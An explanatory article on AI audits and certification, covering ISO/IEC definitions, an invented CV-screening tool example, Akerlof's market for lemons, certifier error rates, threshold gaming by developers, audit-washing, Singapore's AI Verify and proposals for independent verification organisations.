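# AI audits and certification: whether audits should lead to certificates, and what makes a certificate trustworthy

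## What an audit is and what certification adds

An AI audit is a structured, evidence-based examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by someone who reports what they find. AI certification is a formal declaration by an independent body that a named system, company or person meets a written standard. People often confuse the two because a certificate is usually based on an audit, but many audits end only in a report. Whether audits should lead to certificates depends on who needs the result and what they can safely conclude from it.

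As of late 2026, demand for outside checks on AI has grown faster than agreement about what the checks should produce. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, collects calls for such checks from state and federal bills, executive actions and the industry. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, credits three states with the groundwork for audits of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The White House has an accord with AI companies that provides for independent assessments. In response, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though she has a stake in the answer because she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Illinois has ordered audits, but a Chicago Tribune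 opinion column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), says the profession needed to do them does not exist. Certificates are already on offer. In October, the American accountants' body AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced one for AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

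### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

The usual reference for these terms is *Conformity assessment* (2020), or ISO/IEC 17000, a vocabulary from ISO and IEC, the two international organisations that publish most technical standards. It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". This covers testing, inspection, certification and accreditation, as well as a company's own statement that its product complies.

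An evaluation is the smallest of these activities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as anything that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation operating it. A language model's score of 71% on a set of medical questions is an evaluation result, and it involves no pass or fail decision. Developers regularly evaluate their own models, and academics, government institutes and others with access evaluate them too.

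An auditor gathers several kinds of evidence (evaluation results, records, interviews with staff) and reports on what they show together. For ISO/IEC, an audit determines how far something meets specified requirements, which the auditor must have before starting, so an open-ended examination isn't an audit. People who work on AI use the word more loosely and include such examinations. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a government advisory body, usefully distinguishes the two. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing set of standards, while risk assurance asks an open-ended question about how the system works. CDEI complained that people called both "audit", and they still do. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for the technical examination alone and "assurance"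 for technical and process checks together.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) shows how loose audit practice is. The review started from 4,259 documents, nearly all from database searches, and studied the 58 on AI audits that look past the model to its connections with other components, users and systems. Fewer than half used the word "auditor". In 34.5% the audit produced a pass/fail or similar discrete outcome, in 19.0% a summary or report, and in 3.4% (two documents) a standard or certification. One audit could produce several of these. Auditors often mark something as pass or fail, but it is much rarer for anyone to turn that mark into a formal statement for outsiders. The database searches ended in November 2024, so the figures predate the current rush of activity.

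Certification adds a formal statement that the audited object meets the requirements. ISO/IEC define certification as "third-party attestation". Attestation means issuing that statement, and a third party is someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. A buyer who audits a supplier is a second party. The provider is the first party, and so is a consultant from another firm who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control.

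ISO/IEC call a first party's attestation to its own product a declaration. "Self-certification" is therefore a contradiction in terms, as IAF, the accreditors' association, argued in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017). *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) still uses the term for the researchers' own assessment of a system that reads emotions from faces, but concedes that this is not the conformity assessment the EU's AI Act requires.

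Certifiers can themselves be accredited, which means that an accreditor formally recognises them as competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. The accreditor does not vouch for any AI system. ISO advises buyers of certification to look for accreditation, but adds that it is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. IAF was stricter and would count a management system as certified only if an accredited body had issued the certificate.

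### An open question and a closed one

An audit can start with an open question, such as how a system fails, and follow the evidence. Certification requires someone to write down the criteria for passing before the examination begins. Examiners then check the object being certified against each requirement, and the certifier uses their results to decide whether to grant the certificate.

An organisation can be audited or certified only against a standard that contains requirements. ISO 26000, the international guidance on social responsibility, may look to an outsider like the standards companies are certified against, but ANSI (2010), the American standards institute, explained that it contains only guidance and so cannot be used for certification. Much of the writing on responsible AI also lacks requirements. For example, "Developers should consider fairness" is sensible advice, but an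 auditor could not fail anyone on it.

A certificate also requires an examination. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the attestation is based on a decision, which is based on a review of the examination's results. Without an examination, there is nothing to review. For some products, laboratory testing can be enough, without an audit. An audit doesn't require a certificate and can end with the auditor's report.

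CDEI adds that compliance assurance needs independent third parties, while risk assurance benefits from outsiders' expertise but doesn't require their independence. This makes sense because the main reader of an exploratory report is usually the person who commissioned it, who can dispute the findings with the auditors, whereas a certificate's readers are strangers who see only a page or two.

### One CV-screening tool, examined three ways

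Suppose a small software company sells a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and employers interview the top scorers. (The company, the tool and the numbers are all invented.)

The company first hires a research group to look broadly at where the tool goes wrong and for whom. The researchers use a method from discrimination research that CDEI lists as a bias audit. They write 1,000 pairs of CVs with equal qualifications, put a white British-sounding name on one of each pair and a South Asian-sounding name on the other, and submit them all. The tool shortlists 300 of the first set and 270 of the second, so the second group's rate is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90 of the first group's. Although nobody asked about CV layout, the researchers also find and report that the tool loses half the work history from any CV laid out in two columns. They cannot settle whether 0.90 is good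 enough, because nobody has set a standard for it.

Six months later a large employer wants firmer evidence, so the company commissions an audit against a standard with forty requirements. One sets the minimum ratio between groups at 0.95. Another obliges the company to record which version of the tool scored each applicant. The auditors repeat the paired test, read the logs, interview staff and mark each requirement as met or unmet. The tool misses the required ratio but meets the other thirty-nine requirements. If the standard's writers had chosen 0.80 instead, the same tool would have met all forty. The standard doesn't cover two-column CVs, so that fault goes unreported unless an auditor happens to notice it and decides to mention it.

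Even an audit that found no problems would not make the tool certified, because no certifier has yet formally confirmed that it meets a standard. To get certified, the company retrains the tool, raises the ratio to 0.97 and applies to a certifier. The certifier defines what it will examine, sends in auditors, reviews their report and decides whether to certify the tool. If it does, it issues a certificate listing the tool, the version and the standard. Keeping the certificate valid requires repeat checks, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the tool stops meeting the requirements.

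The research group that found the first faults would be a poor choice of certifier if it had also advised on the retraining. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) sets rules for firms that certify how companies manage AI. It bars these firms from advising their certification clients on AI management systems and from carrying out the clients' internal audits, even if they call the audits "inspections". Those rules cover management systems, not tools like this one, but the same reasoning applies, because a certifier that had recommended the fix would be judging its own recommendation.

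| Engagement | Document | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory audit | A report of findings and methods, often with recommendations, and no overall verdict | The company, to fix faults. Outsiders only if the company shares the report and they have the expertise to interpret it |
| Audit against a standard | A report that marks each requirement as met or unmet, with the evidence | The company, and any customer it shows the report to. The customer still has to judge how much each failure matters |
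| Certification | A short certificate, with the detailed audit report behind it | Anyone who trusts the certifier, including employers who have never opened the standard |

A certificate is meant to give others assurance, but ISO/IEC say this assurance is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

### Certifying a management system, a product or a person

The CV tool's certificate is a product certificate. Certifiers also certify management systems and people, and a badge on a company's website rarely makes clear which of these the certifier examined.

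A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to set and pursue objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. A certifier would check whether the CV company has an AI policy, assesses its risks, puts named people in charge and follows up when something goes wrong. The company could do all of this and hold a valid certificate while the 0.90 ratio remained logged as a known risk, with a review scheduled for next spring.

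So the management certificate does not establish that the tool is fair or safe. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes a method for adding a technical diagnosis to these audits, notes that conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify the safety or security of a deployed AI system, even one that controls a physical machine. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that conformity does not amount to compliance with the EU's AI Act either. The ISO/IEC rules for certifiers require them to state on the certificate that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

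The management certificate is still useful, provided buyers don't confuse it with a product certificate. A product certificate covers the version that the examiners saw, and software companies ship new versions constantly. The management certificate covers the people and routines that produce those versions, which change more slowly. Under the same rulebook, a product certification scheme can also draw on an existing management certificate to avoid repeating tests.

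Certificates for people are the most familiar kind. CDEI gives the example of the Certificate of Completion of Training for doctors. A similar certificate for AI auditors might certify an auditor's competence, but it would not certify any tool the auditor had examined.

### Who stands behind a certificate

In the CV tool example, a standard writer set the forty requirements, and an accreditor checked that the certifier was fit to apply them. The certifier sent auditors, who are usually a certifier's own staff, and decided to grant the certificate. The company opened its records to the auditors, received the certificate and put it on its website, where an employer's purchasing manager saw it and relied on it.

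One organisation can combine some of these roles. ISO/IEC's vocabulary allows a certifier to own the scheme it certifies under, which makes it responsible for both the rules and the certification decisions. ISO, by contrast, writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a company that says it is "certified by ISO" is mistaken. ISO also does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification.

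Accreditors already approve firms to certify AI management systems. In July 2026, the US accounting and advisory firm Aprio announced its accreditation to certify organisations against the international AI governance standard, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). An accreditor has vouched for Aprio, so Aprio can now certify its clients, and they can show their certificates to customers. Accreditors have an international body, Global Accreditation Cooperation, which has taken over the work of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF).

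A purchasing manager who doubts a certificate can ask the certifier or the accreditor to confirm it, or look it up in the public database CertSearch. Few will read the standard itself. The applicants whose CVs the tool scores have the most at stake, but they are less able to check the certificate because they may never learn that it or the tool exists.

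## What a pass or fail verdict tells people, and what it hides

An employer choosing a CV-screening tool sees a price, a demonstration and sales claims. The company that built the tool has also seen the test results, the complaints and the list of unfixed faults. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. The main argument for certificates is that the gap hurts honest sellers as well as buyers, and that a verdict from someone trustworthy can close part of it.

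### Good sellers who cannot prove it

Akerlof's classic account, *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), uses the example of second-hand cars. Owners find out whether they have a good car or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who tends to keep it. With fewer good cars on sale, the average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars keep them.

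Akerlof's model shows that trade can stop completely when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose the quality of cars runs evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Both sides could gain from the sale of every car, because buyers value each one 50% more than its owner does. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average quality of the cars on offer is p/2. The average car is then worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price. At prices above 2, every car is on sale, but the average one is still worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

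Real markets are rarely that bleak. In a milder example with invented numbers, a hundred developers each sell a CV tool, and 70 of the tools meet a standard that employers care about. A tool that meets it is worth £100,000 to an employer, and one that doesn't is worth nothing. Employers know the 70% figure but can't tell the tools apart, so they will pay up to £70,000 for any of them. If one of the other 30 developers fixes its tool, the price of every tool rises to £71,000. The fix creates £100,000 of value, but the developer who paid for it collects only £1,000, and its 99 competitors share the rest. This illustrates Akerlof's central point that the rewards for quality go mostly to the whole group of sellers, so each seller has a reason to skimp.

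Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract the effects of uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names, chains, and the licensing of doctors and barbers. He also includes diplomas and degrees, which certify skills that an employer can't see. But he adds that the certifier must be credible. Pupils from unreliable schools have worse prospects because employers can't trust the school's assessment of them. He also warns that these institutions tend to concentrate power, which has its own ill effects.

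*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI and distinguishes two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can detect "credence attributes" only after many observations or at great cost. Bias is an example, because a rejected applicant sees one decision and it takes thousands to see the pattern. Outsiders can't detect "Potemkin attributes" at all. One example is whether a developer tested its system thoroughly before release, because the evidence is in the developer's own files.

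An independent certifier with access to the files and the data can check both kinds once, on behalf of every buyer. Brand names protect buyers less here than they do when people buy hamburgers. A company with a brand has a reason to maintain quality because disappointed customers go elsewhere, but an employer may never learn that a hiring tool rejected the best applicant.

### How much a pass is worth

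Certifiers mistakenly pass some systems that don't meet the standard and refuse some that do. Suppose all 100 developers apply to a certifier that passes 95% of the good tools and 20% of the bad ones. On average it certifies 66.5 of the 70 good tools and 6 of the 30 bad ones, so the chance that a certified tool is good is 66.5 / 72.5, or about 92%.

A lenient certifier passes the same share of good tools but also passes 80% of the bad ones. That lets 24 bad tools through, and the chance that a certified tool is good falls to 66.5 / 90.5, or about 73%. An employer who ignored the certificates and picked a tool at random would have a 70% chance of getting a good one.

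| | Strict certifier | Lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Good tools certified (of 70) | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Bad tools certified (of 30) | 6 | 24 |
| Chance that a certified tool is good | 92% | 73% |
| Chance that a refused tool is good | 13% | 37% |
| What an employer will pay for a certified tool | £91,700 | £73,500 |
| What an employer will pay for a refused tool | £12,700 | £36,800 |

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before certification, the odds that a tool is good are 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by the pass rate for good tools divided by the pass rate for bad ones. For the strict certifier, this ratio is 95/20 = 4.75, which raises the odds to about 11 to 1. For the lenient one, it is 95/80, or about 1.19, which raises them to only about 2.8 to 1. A certifier that passes every tool has a ratio of 1, so its certificates give no information about whether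 a tool is good.

How sure an employer can be after a pass also depends on how many tools are good to begin with. If only 30 of the 100 tools were good, an employer could be just 67% sure that a tool passed by the same strict certifier was good.

Under the strict certifier, fixing a bad tool raises its chance of passing from 20% to 95%, and a certified tool sells for £79,000 more than a refused one. The fix is therefore worth about £59,000 to the developer, compared with £1,000 when there were no certificates. Cihon and colleagues expect insiders to raise their standards for this reason, because they can get credit for doing so. Under the lenient certifier, the same fix is worth only about £5,500, because a bad tool would probably have passed anyway.

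Yet every developer in the lenient scheme wants the certificate, because a tool without one sells for half the price. Strong demand for a certificate from developers is therefore poor evidence that people buying the tools learn anything from it.

This example makes the certificate look more informative than it would often be, because it assumes that every developer applies and that the employer knows the two pass rates. In a voluntary scheme, many uncertified tools come from developers who never applied, so the lack of a certificate means less. To find the pass rates, someone would have to re-examine a sample of passed and refused systems with a better test than the certifier used. Without those figures, buyers have to judge the certificate by how the certifier works. Cihon and colleagues conclude from research on older certificates that certifiers should assess repeatedly and send qualified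 independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on what the applicant provides.

### Forty findings in one bit

Even a certifier that never made a mistake would leave out information. The CV company's auditors checked forty requirements, but a reader of the certificate learns only that the tool passed. A tool with a ratio between groups of 0.96 gets the same certificate as one with 0.99. A tool that narrowly misses one requirement gets no certificate, just like one that fails thirty.

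The usual defence of a pass or fail verdict is that most readers can't use much more detail. A purchasing manager comparing six tools won't read six audit reports. That's a fair reason to keep the result short, but it could include a little more than pass or fail. When IEEE, the engineers' association, was planning a single quality mark for transparency, accountability and bias, Cihon and colleagues recommended a separate mark for each.

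Brundage and colleagues instead propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the system is. A very thorough audit could still produce very bad results. A buyer who sees only the level learns no more about the system than one who sees only a pass, so buyers need the findings too. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors give the full report to the company's board and publish a summary or redacted version for everyone else.

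### Aiming just above the line

If the certificate requires a ratio of 0.95, it gives a developer at 0.96 no reason to reach 0.99. A developer at 0.94 has a strong reason to raise its score, but it could do that without improving the tool's hiring decisions in general, for example by training the tool on CVs that resemble the ones in the test. It could also retake the test. A tool whose true ratio is exactly 0.95 will pass about half the time, depending on which CVs the testers draw, so three attempts with fresh CVs give it nearly a 90% chance of passing at least once.

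Certifiers can make a pass harder to game by counting every attempt, requiring a margin above the line to allow for measurement error, and keeping the test CVs secret. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics instead of checking the ones the company picked, and to protect the criteria against gaming. Extra grades at 0.97 and 0.99 would also give developers a reason to exceed the minimum, although scores would cluster just above each new line too.

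A minimum standard is still useful. The invented CV company retrained its tool because the standard required it. Where the worst systems cause most of the harm, making every system meet a low standard may be most of what the public needs.

A harder problem is that developers improve what the standard measures and neglect the rest. Cihon and colleagues describe a "waterbed effect", in which pushing a problem down in one place makes it rise in another. Their example is a performance standard that developers meet by using more computing power, which raises energy use. The CV company could spend its whole budget on the ratio between groups while the tool went on misreading two-column CVs. Brundage and colleagues want examiners to be free to widen their questions when something odd turns up, which would help. But a certifier can't refuse a certificate over a fault the standard doesn't mention,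 so the finding has to go into a report.

### "Certified" and "safe"

Many people will take a certificate to mean that the system is safe. How wrong they are depends on the standard. Suppose 80% of the CV tools that meet the standard are free of serious faults, compared with 60% of those that don't. If 74% of all the tools are then free of serious faults, so are 78% of those the strict certifier has passed. The certifier did its job well, but its certificate hardly helps the employer because the standard has so little to do with serious faults.

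Cihon and colleagues call this "means-ends decoupling", meaning that the criteria don't achieve the scheme's purpose even when properly enforced. They use "symbol-substance decoupling" for the failure in the previous example, where certificates went to systems that didn't meet the criteria. Better examiners would fix that failure, but only a better standard would fix means-ends decoupling.

Narrower wording would prevent some misreading. Instead of "certified fair AI", a certificate could say "in March, version 4.2 shortlisted CVs with South Asian-sounding names at no less than 0.95 times the rate for white British-sounding names, in a test on office jobs". Few readers would mistake this for a general promise of safety. Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to each conclusion, so that the conclusion lapses when the conditions no longer hold. But the company does the advertising,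 and it puts the badge on its home page and the careful wording on page two of a PDF.

A weak or ill-defined audit can make a company look more accountable than it is. Goodman and Tréhu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022) calls this audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. Even audits required by law may change little. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour.

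In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how financial, environmental and health audits work and found no single model. They concluded that audits are unlikely to make anyone accountable for algorithms without sustained attention to the institutions around those audits.

Audit-washing doesn't require a certificate, since a company can use a vague report with a reputable auditor's logo. Certification makes it harder in one respect, because critics can check the company against a published standard. But readers can see when a report is flimsy, while a certificate alone doesn't show them whether the examination behind it was thorough. So this criticism is mainly about weak examinations, and it is most serious where people see only the verdict.

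### Writing criteria before the science settles

For much of AI, nobody is sure yet what a standard should require. CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend, and sees little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI are giving outside evaluators more work while doubts persist about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body for frontier developers, called the supply of outside assessors "relatively nascent", with few organisations in the field and methods that change as the models change.

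Criteria written in these conditions can do harm later. Cihon and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires developers to use a particular dataset because it represents different groups well, which will hold them back once a better one appears. They suggest that schemes appoint experts to revise the criteria periodically, or include a sunset clause, which ends the scheme unless someone updates the criteria. They also recommend relying on requirements that go out of date slowly, such as ethics training for developers. But meeting such a requirement doesn't ensure that a product is fair, since a company can train all its staff in ethics and still sell a tool that ranks people by their surnames.

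Someone also has to decide what a certified system should achieve. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), from a working group convened by Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute and two partners, argues that governments should decide this, not standards committees. Early AI standards described how a company should make decisions without specifying whether the goal was safety, efficiency or profit. Unless governments set the objectives, the group warned, assessors won't know what to look for and buyers won't be able to compare certificates.

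The group still wanted certification to start. It thought certifiers could build useful first schemes from existing work on governance and risk, and learn from those schemes. Some of its members came from firms that sell audits and assurance, including Ernst & Young, which is a reason to give its optimism slightly less weight.

The better argument for starting early is that buyers now have only weak evidence to rely on. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests that the companies run themselves or on outside assessors that the companies select. A verdict doesn't have to be very good to improve on that, but it can still leave buyers worse off if they trust it more than they ever trusted the companies' marketing.

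### AI Verify, a test with no pass mark

Singapore tried testing AI systems without giving a verdict. AI Verify, which two government agencies launched as a pilot in May 2022, combines a written framework with software that companies can run on their own systems or hand to an outside assessor. The early software handled models that sort things into categories or predict a number. It tested them for fairness, explainability and robustness, then generated a report.

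The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023) says that the toolkit "does not define ethical standards (i.e. no pass or fail)". Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information had presented the pilot similarly at its launch. In *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, it described the pilot as a way to validate developers' claims about their systems. It added that a tested system might still carry risks or biases and that the tests didn't guarantee complete safety. A developer who claims that a tool treats two groups alike can use the toolkit to produce figures on how it treats each group, and readers decide whether those figures are good enough.

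The current version of the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 process checks under eleven principles, from one check on explainability to 17 on safety. Each check lists an outcome, a process for achieving it, and evidence that the company followed the process. For transparency, the process might be writing a policy on what to tell consumers, and the evidence would be the policy document. In May 2025 the foundation extended the framework to generative AI.

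Leaving out the pass mark avoids several problems with verdicts. Developers have no threshold to barely clear. The foundation could add generative AI without deciding which old certificates were still valid, because it had never issued any. A common set of tests also lets a skilled buyer compare two systems in more detail than two certificates would.

But it only partly solves the problem that Akerlof described. A developer who dislikes the results can keep them private. A small employer who does get the report may not know how to interpret a fairness figure. Many of the process checks require a document, which shows that the company has a policy but reveals much less about whether anyone follows it.

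In May 2026 Singapore announced a pass or fail scheme for firms that test AI systems, rather than for the systems themselves. Under the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* programme, planned for the third quarter of 2026, firms can apply for free accreditation that lasts 12 months. The minister responsible wanted people to have confidence in the testers, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). Giving testers a pass or fail verdict is sensible because a firm's competence probably changes more slowly than a model does, and an accreditor can judge it without first deciding how fair a CV tool has to be.

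### Who wants verdicts, and who doubts them

Fathom, a US non-profit, makes the most direct case for a verdict. It promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to assess AI systems. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that the government set the safety outcomes, competing IVOs check whether systems achieve them, and companies take part voluntarily to earn a "trusted signal" and some legal clarity. This is close to Akerlof's remedy, with a government vouching for the certifier's credibility. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, including AI labs.

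Fathom responds to the charge of audit-washing by saying that IVOs must test the models themselves. In a longer version of the article, it compares this to crash-testing a car, as opposed to auditing a company's paperwork. Car testers have agreed on what the car should hit and at what speed, but CDT complains that AI assessors have no such agreement.

Supporters of verification also disagree about what should follow a bad result. According to Fathom, a federal draft bill would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a deployment. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block or deter a deployment, while OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role.

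AVERI, the research institute behind the proposal for graded levels, wants outside audits of every frontier developer. The audits need grades because auditors can't yet reach the top levels, where they could rule out serious deception by the company. An unqualified pass for a frontier developer would therefore overstate what anyone knows. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that companies shouldn't check their own safety work, whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or an unusually dangerous one. But he doubts that requiring government approval before release will often be the right approach, and he worries that auditors will produce poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines.

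Fathom is one of AVERI's funders, so the two are not rival camps. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has its own certificate to promote, also funds AVERI. No single donor provides most of AVERI's money.

The Center for Democracy and Technology is harder to classify, because it objects to bad design. It accepts that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that companies lack. But it warns that a badly designed system could miss the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

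At a July 2025 hearing on a Californian bill to register AI auditors, the state's Chamber of Commerce called the measure "premature", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-generated summary of the session. The Chamber argued that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, so a register would encourage uneven work and distrust. It would hold off on the register until the science matures. CDT starts from much the same premise but wants policymakers to design the system with more care in the meantime.

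California's governor signed that bill in September 2026, along with another that sets criteria for designating IVOs, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. The industry was divided on the bills. OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because national and international standards were still developing and a Californian regime could add to the confusion.

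Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, suggesting something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves. He asked for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". It is easier to make a report dynamic and adaptable than a certificate, because a certificate needs criteria that stay fixed long enough for developers to meet them.

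Other critics would take the verdict away from auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to IVOs because developers would choose their own. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk loses money if they get it wrong. An insurer can refuse cover, which is much like failing an audit. But if it agrees, it sets a premium based on its judgement of the risk, so a developer with a slightly safer system could pay slightly less.

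## The standards a certificate is measured against

A certificate means only that a system or company met certain written requirements. If those requirements are vague, two honest certifiers can reach opposite verdicts on the same system without either making a mistake. Certifiers therefore need more precise definitions than insurers, who can price a risk that nobody has defined very precisely.

### Turning "the system is fair" into a requirement

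The EU relies on technical standards to fill in the details of its laws, so it has had to work out what makes a requirement checkable. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission how it would review standards for AI. The Commission replied that its checklist requires wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and reproducible tests that show objectively whether a product complies.

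"The system is fair" fails on both counts. Before anyone can test it, the standard's writers have to decide what the examiners will test, what they will measure, how they will measure it and what result is good enough. A second team of examiners also has to be able to repeat the work and reach the same verdict. For the invented CV-screening tool, the result might look like this:

| What the writers must settle | Wording for the CV tool | What the wording leaves out |
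|---|---|---|
| The object | Version 4.2, scoring CVs for office jobs | Other versions, warehouse jobs, and what employers do with the scores |
| The criterion | The shortlisting rate for CVs with South Asian-sounding names, divided by the rate for the same CVs with white British-sounding names | Age, sex, disability and every other ethnic group |
| The test method | 4,000 matched pairs of CVs that the developer has never seen | Any bias that a change of name doesn't trigger, such as marking people down for career gaps |
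| The pass mark | A ratio of at least 0.95 | The remaining gap between 0.95 and 1 |
| Agreement between examiners | Two laboratories, using different CVs, get ratios within 0.03 of each other | Questions on which competent examiners disagree |

The test uses 4,000 pairs because with fewer, chance would affect the result too much. For example, a tool might have a true ratio of exactly 0.95, shortlist 30% of the CVs with white British-sounding names, and change its decision on 4.5% of CVs when the name changes. If it were tested many times, each time on a different set of 1,000 pairs, 95% of the tests would give a ratio between about 0.91 and 0.99. With 4,000 pairs, the range narrows to between 0.93 and 0.97. Halving the range again would take 16,000 pairs.

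Other requirements call for judgement, such as whether a company trains its staff adequately, and the raw agreement between auditors on these can be misleading. Suppose two auditors separately assess the same forty requirements, each finds four unmet, and they agree on 36. That is 90% agreement, but only two of the failures are the same. Auditors who each failed a tenth of the requirements at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The pair's agreement is therefore 8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18, which gives a score of 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

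Examiners can also agree perfectly on the results of a test that measures the wrong thing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that applying a method well doesn't show that the method can support the claim. It suggests borrowing from forensic science, where reviewers have examined the evidence behind whole methods. It also cites US guidance on nuclear licensing, which covers comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. For the CV tool, a validation study might follow real applicants. If tools that scored 0.99 on the name test turned away qualified South Asian applicants as often as tools that scored 0.85, the score wouldn't help predict how a tool treats those applicants, even if every examiner got the same score.

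Even a valid test captures only one meaning of fairness. Take 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with 400 qualified people in the first group and 200 in the second, perhaps because the second had worse schools. A tool that shortlists exactly the qualified people makes no errors, but it shortlists 40% of the first group and 20% of the second. To equalise the rates, it would have to reject some qualified people or shortlist some unqualified ones. The name test doesn't address this conflict, because it only checks whether changing the name on a CV changes the decision. A reader who sees "0.95" on a certificate won't know that someone had to choose between these meanings of fairness.

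Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, describe the same narrowing as a series of layers. A law demands fairness, a standard says what fairness requires, a procedure sets out how to assess it, tools and metrics produce the figures, and a certificate records the result. They observe that laws often stop at the first layer, requiring an assessment without specifying a method. One of their examples of a standard that goes further is from India, whose Telecommunication Engineering Centre published a procedure in 2023 for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, with a certification process attached. (Agarwal works for the government department that the centre belongs to.)

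### Standards for companies and standards for systems

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI published in December 2023, has the same structure as ISO's other management standards. A company must decide which of its activities the management system will cover, adopt an AI policy, name the people in charge, assess risks, keep records and audit itself. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, the life cycle of a system and information for users. The company compares its own controls with this list and writes a "statement of applicability", in which it identifies the listed controls it uses and explains why it left out the others.

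Auditors can check all of this, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard has no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups, so the CV company could hold a certificate with its ratio still at 0.90.

The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the quality management standard for the EU's AI Act and ruled it unsuitable, finding fundamental differences in how the two systems define risk and what they are for. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which includes anything that might stop a company from reaching its own goals, while the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The CV company could reasonably list discrimination as a legal and reputational risk to itself under ISO's definition, but under the Act's it has to start with the harm to applicants who didn't get an interview.

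Standards for systems are narrower and more technical. Agarwal and Nene list ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into categories, and ISO/IEC 24029-2, which covers how well neural networks withstand inputs that someone has altered to fool them. IEEE 3129 has test procedures for the robustness of image recognition. These standards mostly cover how to measure, so a certifier still needs a pass mark from somewhere else. That is partly unavoidable, because an error rate that is fine for sorting holiday photos could be disastrous for finding tumours. IEEE 7001 comes closer to a basis for certification because it defines measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, so a buyer or regulator could demand a particular level.

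Most of these standards deal with a well-defined task, so they are hard to apply to a general-purpose model that can both write code and give medical advice. Frontier developers have partly filled that gap with safety frameworks, in which a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous, describes how it will test for them and commits to safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. An outside auditor can check whether the company did what it promised.

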